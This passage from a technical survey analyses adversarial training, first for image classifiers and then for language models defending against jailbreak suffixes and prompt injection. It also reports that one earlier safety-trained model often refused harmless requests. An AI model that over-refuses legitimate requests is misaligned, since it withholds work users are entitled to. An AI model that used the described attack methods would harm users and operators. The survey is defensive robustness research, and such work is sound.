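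A bound on the worst-case loss over the whole population does not capture this drop in accuracy. The true staircase minimises the population loss with and without an attacker, and accuracy drops only because the learner trains on a sample.

Raghunathan and colleagues then trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in clean test error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the subsets grew. They extrapolate that enough data would close the gap, and unlabelled images already help to narrow it. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, with adversarial training improving clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reducing it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found no harm on MNIST at any sample size, and they attribute the disagreement to a different initialisation.

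### A model in which more data first widens the gap

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) analyses a model in which the gap can grow or shrink. Each feature has mean $\mu$ for positive examples and $-\mu$ for negative ones, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The weights lie between $-1$ and 1, and the loss is the negative of the margin, so training can set each weight separately.

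Let $\bar u$ be the average of label times feature over the training sample. Ordinary training sets the weight to 1 if $\bar u$ is positive and to $-1$ if it is negative. Adversarial training does the same if $|\bar u|>\varepsilon$, but otherwise sets the weight to zero, because the attacker could more than cancel the feature's contribution. The gap is the difference in expected loss on clean test data between the two methods. The table shows this gap for $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=2$, as a percentage of the value it approaches when $\varepsilon>\mu$.

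| Training examples | Gap at ε = 0.9 | Gap at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 32% | 67% |
| 30 | 39% | 91% |
| 100 | 31% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 100% |

With one example, both learners are close to guessing. Additional examples help ordinary training first, so the gap widens. If $\varepsilon<\mu$, the average eventually settles above $\varepsilon$ and adversarial training catches up. If $\varepsilon>\mu$, it never does. Chen and colleagues prove that for $\varepsilon<\mu$ the gap grows at least until the number of examples reaches

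$$2\ln\Big(\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\Big)\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\Big)^2,$$

provided that the logarithmic factor exceeds 3/2. This is about 18 in the example and tends to infinity as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu$.

In the model, part of the accuracy loss persists even with unlimited data, while the rest eventually disappears as the sample grows. The model also suggests how experiments at different sample sizes could produce opposite trends, though nobody has shown that this happened on CIFAR-10. The gap in the model is never negative, so the model cannot explain why adversarial training sometimes improves clean accuracy.

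The loss becomes negative for large margins, so its worst-case average is not an upper bound on the robust risk, and the result does not test any such bound. A smaller average margin also need not mean more errors. The finite-sample bounds limit how far each learner's test loss can exceed its own training loss, not the difference between two learners, so they do not predict the widening.

### How far apart are the classes?

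If images of different classes were close together, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between images of different classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. One of their datasets, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

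| Dataset | 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The last two rows leave out a few training images that were extremely noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. In SVHN, this removed three of the 73,257 training images.

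When all possible inputs of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that predicts the class whose set of possible inputs is nearest has zero robust risk for every radius below $r$. This is because an attacked input is less than $r$ from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than $r$ from every other class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

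The measurement rules out one simple explanation for the loss of accuracy, that benchmark images with different labels lie too close together. Some function classifies all of the images correctly under every attack of the usual size. But the distances are between samples, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and a sample can look well separated when the distribution is not. Data from the construction by Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though the trade-off there is provable. With 10,000 noisy features, the closest pair of examples with opposite labels among 50,000 would almost certainly be more than 3 apart, compared with $2\varepsilon=0.16$.

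Separation also does not imply that anyone can learn the robust classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) considers a family of distributions that all have a perfectly robust classifier and for which an algorithm always learns a perfectly accurate linear classifier. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem shows that these two conditions do not guarantee that a robust classifier is learnable.

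Suppose, for example, that an input has 100 features equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and that an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the $2^{100}$ patterns. Another feature is $0.01$ for positive examples and $-0.01$ for negative ones. Inputs with different labels are at least 2 apart, so a classifier that looked up each pattern's label in a complete table would be robust at $\varepsilon=0.02$. Ordinary training needs only the small feature, but a robust learner has to ignore it because a perturbation of that size can flip its sign. The learner then has to rely on the patterns, and 50,000 training examples provide no information about the labels of unseen patterns.

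Experiments by Yang and colleagues also point to poor generalisation as the problem. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images, whereas an ordinary network reached 100% and 93.81%. They then added dropout, a standard method for improving generalisation that switches off random neurons during training. With TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.83% to 93.46% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 58.12% to 63.24%. With PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Dropout thus recovered some of the lost clean accuracy, although these CIFAR-10 networks stayed at least seven points behind ordinary training.

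Later networks have reduced the loss of accuracy much further. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 collection classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, which is more than the ordinary ResNet of Tsipras and colleagues. This comparison understates the loss, because an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same data, would probably be more accurate still.

If the classes are truly separated, the exact worst-case cross-entropy can come arbitrarily close to zero, so this bound predicts no loss of accuracy at its minimum. It is not known how accurate a network is when training stops far above that minimum.

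### Smaller margins and lower confidence

In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) studied what adversarial training changes inside a network by training a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with attack radii of 4, 8 and 16. As the radius grew, the training loss rose and the test loss tended to fall. The gap between them therefore shrank, as expected from a regulariser, but the test error rate rose.

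Test loss can fall while errors increase if the network becomes less confident. Suppose an ordinary network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on nine images and 0.001 on a tenth. Its average cross-entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.70. A less confident network that gives the true class 0.8 on eight images and 0.4 on the other two, misclassifying both, makes twice as many errors, but its average cross-entropy is about half as large, at 0.36.

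The measured margins, which are the differences between the true class's score and the highest other score, fit this description. They became more concentrated around zero as the radius increased, on both training and test images. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the weight matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and in most layers they varied less at radius 16 than at radius 4. A layer with factors 3 and 0.5 can amplify a difference between classes and damp other changes, whereas a layer with factors 1 and 1 scales both equally. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the network cannot distinguish adversarial changes from real differences between classes, and so smooths out both.

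The lower confidence explains the lower test loss better than it explains the additional errors. Dividing every score by ten concentrates the margins around zero without changing any prediction. Errors increase only if some margins change sign, and the margin distributions do not show why these particular images cross the boundary. An input with a small margin can also still be far from the boundary, because adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to changes in the input.

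A robust-risk bound based on the input gradient predicts the reduced sensitivity but not the lost accuracy. The generalisation bound that Wen and colleagues derive is misleading here. Apart from a term that depends on the sample size, it limits the gap between training and test loss to

$$\max\{0,\,1-u_{\min}/\gamma\},$$

where $u_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the margins near the training examples and $\gamma$ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. Larger margins make this bound smaller, yet in the experiments the networks with smaller margins had the smaller gap. Wen and colleagues concede that the bound may be loose and use it only to choose which quantities to measure.

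### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

In all these cases adversarial training at least makes the network more robust. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found that it can make the network less robust when the training set is small and the attack is directed, meaning that it uses its budget to remove the information that identifies the class. A sticker on a traffic sign is an example, as long as people can still recognise the sign.

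In the linear model, the first feature is $r/2$ for positive examples and $-r/2$ for negative ones. The other $d-1$ features are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and there are fewer examples than noise features. The attacker can change only the first feature, by less than $r/2$, so a classifier that uses this feature alone has zero robust risk.

The worst margin at training radius $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ is $y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}|w_1|$, so the penalty falls only on $w_1$, the one useful weight. An $\ell_\infty$ attack would also penalise the weights on the noise features.

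The attack effectively moves the two classes closer together along the first feature, from a distance of $r$ to $r-2\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$, and leaves the noise as it was. With so few examples, the noise features alone can separate the training data perfectly, with a margin $\gamma$ of about $\sigma\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$. The classifier with the largest worst-case margin, which gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches, has a first weight proportional to $r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ and a total weight on the noise proportional to $\gamma$. Under a test attack of radius $\varepsilon$, its robust risk is

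$$R_{\text{rob}}=\Phi\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}})(r/2-\varepsilon)}{\sigma\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. The robust risk rises with every increase in the training radius. Clarysse and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the increase that holds with high probability, and they extend the theorem to small $\ell_1$ attacks. The dual norm there is the largest single weight, which in their setting is the weight on the first feature.

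In one of their simulations $d=1{,}000$, $n=50$, $r=6$, $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=2.5$. With $\gamma=4.47$, the formula gives:

| Training radius | Natural risk | Boundary risk | Robust risk | Natural risk plus flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| 1.5 | 15.7% | 27.6% | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| 2 | 25.1% | 20.4% | 45.5% | 59.7% |
| 2.5 | 36.9% | 10.9% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

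Adversarial training reduces the boundary risk, as intended, but raises the natural risk by a larger amount. The last column is the upper bound that TRADES starts from. The bound holds in every row, but between the last two rows it falls while the robust risk rises.

The same happened with real images. Clarysse and colleagues trained networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images against an attacker who blacks out a 2×2-pixel square, and tested every position of the square. The table gives error rates in percent, first for ordinary and then for adversarial training.

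| Network | Natural risk | Robust risk | Flip probability | Natural risk plus flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 44 → 52 | 64 → 66 | 50 → 40 | 94 → 92 |
| ResNet-50 | 45 → 53 | 62 → 68 | 47 → 45 | 92 → 98 |
| VGG-11 | 40 → 48 | 55 → 63 | 43 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| VGG-16 | 41 → 50 | 60 → 65 | 48 → 42 | 89 → 92 |

All four networks became less robust. But the bound improved by two points for ResNet-34 and by one for VGG-11, though the VGG-11 change could be due to rounding. Anyone who used this bound to choose between the two ResNet-34 networks would have picked the less robust one.

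Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training raised the robust risk even further. This is the opposite of catastrophic overfitting, which a stronger training attack fixes. The increase fits the mechanism, since a better attack removes more of the useful information from the training images.

Clarysse and colleagues found the effect again with photographs of water birds and land birds, where the attacker blurred the bird or changed its brightness. With 20 training images and the brightness attack, early stopping narrowed the difference, but the robust risk was still 33.5% with adversarial training and 29.1% with ordinary training. With more than about 200 images, adversarial training made the network more robust. It also helped with the masks on CIFAR-10 when the training set was large enough.

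## Can the same reasoning explain adversarial training of language models?

Adversarial training can also teach a language model to refuse harmful requests that an attacker has disguised or padded with extra text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) explains this with an upper bound on the robust risk of a much simpler model. The bound falls as the training attack gets stronger, but the risk itself can rise. The bound never drops below twice the risk of a model that ignores its input.

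### Training on perturbed embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request. Automated attacks often search over combinations of tokens, which is slow because there are exponentially many. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a standard search evaluates the model hundreds of thousands of times to compute one attack.

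Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), lets the attacker change the embeddings instead. Each token's embedding may move by up to $\varepsilon$, so PGD can compute the attack, here in ten steps. Let $e(x)$ be the embeddings of a harmful request, $y_h$ a harmful answer and $y_s$ a refusal. The attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ that makes $y_h$ most likely, and training minimises

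$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(y_h\,|\,e(x)+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_s\,|\,e(x)+\delta)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x)\big].$$

The last term covers ordinary requests with good answers $y$. Without it, the model could learn to refuse everything. Training with CAT took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searches over tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, while CAT models refused far fewer.

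The CAT loss is not an upper bound on the risk from text attacks. Many of these attacks add tokens to the prompt, but CAT only moves the embeddings of existing tokens. The radius was also only 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, which is probably too small to reach another token's embedding. Robustness to embedding attacks therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to text attacks, and Fu and Wang set out to explain why it does carry over.

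### Regression from examples in a prompt

The model is a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearity. Its prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ with $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, followed by a new input $x_q$. The vector $w$ differs from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples to predict $w\cdot x_q$. An embedding matrix $E$ turns each input $x$ into $Ex$.

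The training attack moves the embedding of every example by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. The test attack moves the last $M$ inputs themselves by up to $r$, to imitate a jailbreak that appends text to a request. The robust risk $R$ is half the average squared error under the test attack.

Fu and Wang first replace the worst-case training loss with an upper bound that has a closed-form formula. They then find the attention weights that minimise this upper bound, and finally they bound the robust risk of the resulting model. With independent inputs of variance 1 in $d$ dimensions, the last step gives

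$$R\le\frac{\big(g+d\,M^2r^2/N^2\big)\sum_i s_i^4}{\big(g\,s_{\min}^2+d\,\varepsilon^2\big)^2}+d,\qquad g=\frac{N+d+1}{N},$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values, or stretching factors, of $E$. The embedding dimension must not exceed $d$.

The published theorem has $M$ where it should have $M^2$, apparently because one step of the proof counts a single perturbation when the attacker has $M$. This error can make the published bound too low for strong attacks. With $d=1$, $M=N=10$, $E=1$, $\varepsilon=0$ and $r=3$, the robust risk is 2.83, but the published constants give a bound of 2.46. The corrected bound is 8.08.

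### The bound falls while the risk rises

For a fixed embedding matrix, a larger $\varepsilon$ makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller. Fu and Wang conclude that this clearly explains why perturbing embeddings protects a model against attacks on its input. The one-dimensional case is simple enough to check the conclusion. With $E=s$, the trained model predicts

$$c\cdot\Big(\frac1N\sum_i x_iy_i\Big)\cdot x_q,\qquad c=\frac{s^2}{g\,s^2+\varepsilon^2}.$$

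Training on perturbed embeddings therefore shrinks the predictions towards zero, much as ridge regression does. For $N=M=10$ and $s=1$, the exact risks and the corrected bound are:

| Embedding radius ε | Factor c | Risk without attack | Risk at r = 1 | Bound at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 2.53 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

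At $r=1$, training with $\varepsilon=1$ makes the model more robust, but a larger radius makes it less robust again. Against a very weak attack, training with any of these radii increases the risk. The bound falls in every case, so we can't use it to tell which radius is best or whether adversarial training helps.

The additive constant $d$ has a similar effect, because it puts the bound above $d$ for every model. A model that always answers 0 has a risk of $d/2$, and no attack can change its answer, so the bound can never prove that a trained model is better than one that ignores its prompt.

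A more direct argument explains the transfer from embeddings to inputs in this model. Moving an input by $r$ moves its embedding by at most $s_{\max}r$. If $\varepsilon\ge s_{\max}r$, the training attacker can reproduce every test attack, so the worst-case training loss is itself an upper bound on the robust risk. The same argument applied to kernel methods, where attacks on the features could reproduce attacks on the input. It does not extend to jailbreaks, because small changes to the existing embeddings cannot reproduce added text.

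### Larger embeddings weaken the training attack

The factor $c$ depends only on the ratio $\varepsilon/s$, so a model with larger embeddings is less affected by a fixed $\varepsilon$. Fu and Wang treat a term that contains $E$ as a constant when they solve the training problem. Their solution therefore gives the best attention weights for a given embedding matrix, but training can reduce the loss further by enlarging the matrix.

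At $\varepsilon=1$, increasing $s$ from 1 to 10 lowers the training objective from 1.09 to 0.35. It also raises $c$ from 0.45 to 0.83, almost its value without adversarial training. The bound at $r=1$ rises from 1.45 to 2.50, so most of the apparent benefit of the larger radius disappears.

The theory does not rule this out, but it did not happen in their experiments on language models, where the mean singular value of the embedding matrix changed by less than 2%. Those models started from pretrained embeddings and trained for only 60 steps.

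### Penalising uneven singular values

The bound contains the fourth powers of all singular values in the numerator and the smallest singular value in the denominator. It is therefore small when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang turn this into a penalty, as earlier researchers did with the weight norms in generalisation bounds. Their method, Embedding-Regularized Continuous Adversarial Training (ER-CAT), adds

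$$\beta\sum_i\big(s_i-\bar s\big)^2$$

to the CAT loss, where $\bar s$ is the mean singular value. The sum is proportional to the variance of the singular values.

Suppose $d=2$, $N=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, and that one matrix has singular values 1 and 1 while another has 1.5 and 0.5. Without a test attack, the bound is 2.8 for the equal values and 11.8 for the unequal ones. The exact risks are 0.29 and 0.38, so the bound ranks the two matrices correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference. Under a strong enough attack the ranking reverses, because the attacker can shift the predictions about 9% further when the singular values are equal. So even in the linear model, equal singular values do not always make predictions more robust.

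### Tests on six language models

Fu and Wang trained six open models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on 100 harmful requests. Four of their six attacks append text found by a search, and the other two rewrite the whole request. They tried each attack prompt five times, and another language model judged whether the answer was harmful. They measured usefulness by win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model, after correcting for length. A win rate of 50% means equal quality.

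The table averages the attack success rate over the six attacks.

| Model | Attack success, original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate, original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
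| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |
| Mean | 39.5% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 82.6% | 47.4% | 50.7% |

CAT made every model much harder to attack but also much less useful. The evidence for the additional penalty is weaker, because ER-CAT did not improve both averages on any model. It was more robust than CAT but slightly less useful on Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and less robust but more useful on Vicuna and Mistral. On Llama-3.1 and Gemma it was slightly less robust and also less useful, and its win rate on Llama-3.1 was 16 points lower. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off, which fits the results on the first four models.

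Besides the penalty, the two methods also differ in the weight $\alpha$ on the safety loss, which was 0.5 for CAT and 0.1 for ER-CAT. The lower weight could by itself preserve usefulness. A fair test would train with $\alpha=0.1$ and no penalty. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models showed no clear trend, which Fu and Wang attribute to the way their optimiser rescales gradients. ER-CAT did make the singular values more even, but they concede that the change may have been too small.

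Other settings also have large effects. CAT limits how far training pushes down each part of the safety loss, and Fu and Wang relaxed these limits for both methods. That alone raised Vicuna's win rate under CAT from 23.6% to 36.7%, although it lowered Llama-3.1's from 52.5% to 45.7%.

### Short attacks in training, long attacks at test time

An earlier paper used the same kind of model to study the length of an attack. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, appended $M_{\text{train}}$ perturbed examples to each prompt in training and $M_{\text{test}}$ at test time. There is no embedding matrix in this version, so both attacks change the inputs directly. If the attack radius grows as $\sqrt d$ and neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt, the robust risk is at most of order

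$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

The last term stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows in proportion to the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$. Doubling the length of the attacks in training is therefore enough to keep the bound constant when the attacks at test time become four times as long. This bound also has a large additive constant, at least four times the risk of always answering 0.

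Fu and colleagues then trained five language models on text attacks that append 5 to 50 tokens, and tested them against attacks of up to 120 tokens. Training with 20 tokens lowered the attacks' success rate by at least 30% in every setting and took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens.

For the attack used in training, the success rate correlated strongly with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, with a coefficient above 0.7 on all five models. For the four other suffix attacks, the correlation was significant on only some of the models. Fu and colleagues point out that for two of these attacks, training had already reduced the success rate to nearly zero on most models, which leaves little variation to explain.

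The correlation supports the practical advice better than the square root. If longer test attacks are stronger and longer training attacks give better protection, the success rate would probably also correlate with $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$. The theory also does not cover attacks that rewrite the request. Training reduced the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna from 84% to between 42% and 55%, but using longer suffixes in training did not consistently help.

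### From regression to refusals

Fu and Wang defend the comparison with language models on three grounds. Looking up a token's embedding is a matrix multiplication, as in their model. Both kinds of training perturb embeddings to make the model robust, and both kinds of test attack change part of a sequence.

But the linear model predicts a number, and its attacker wants any large error. A jailbreak attacker wants a particular kind of answer, and the language model has to recognise which requests are harmful. The linear model has no such distinction to make. With the embeddings held fixed, a larger training radius only shrinks its predictions towards zero, so it cannot explain how a language model learns to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

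How well training on embedding attacks protects against text attacks also seems to depend on the task. *SecPO* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes for a user. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six versions of embedding attacks left attack success rates between 2.2% and 7.0%, whereas training on fixed examples of injected text left a rate of 1.8%. Another option is to train on both text attacks and embedding attacks, as in MixAT, a method described in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026). If embedding attacks covered all text attacks, as they can cover input attacks in the linear model, adding text attacks would be unnecessary.
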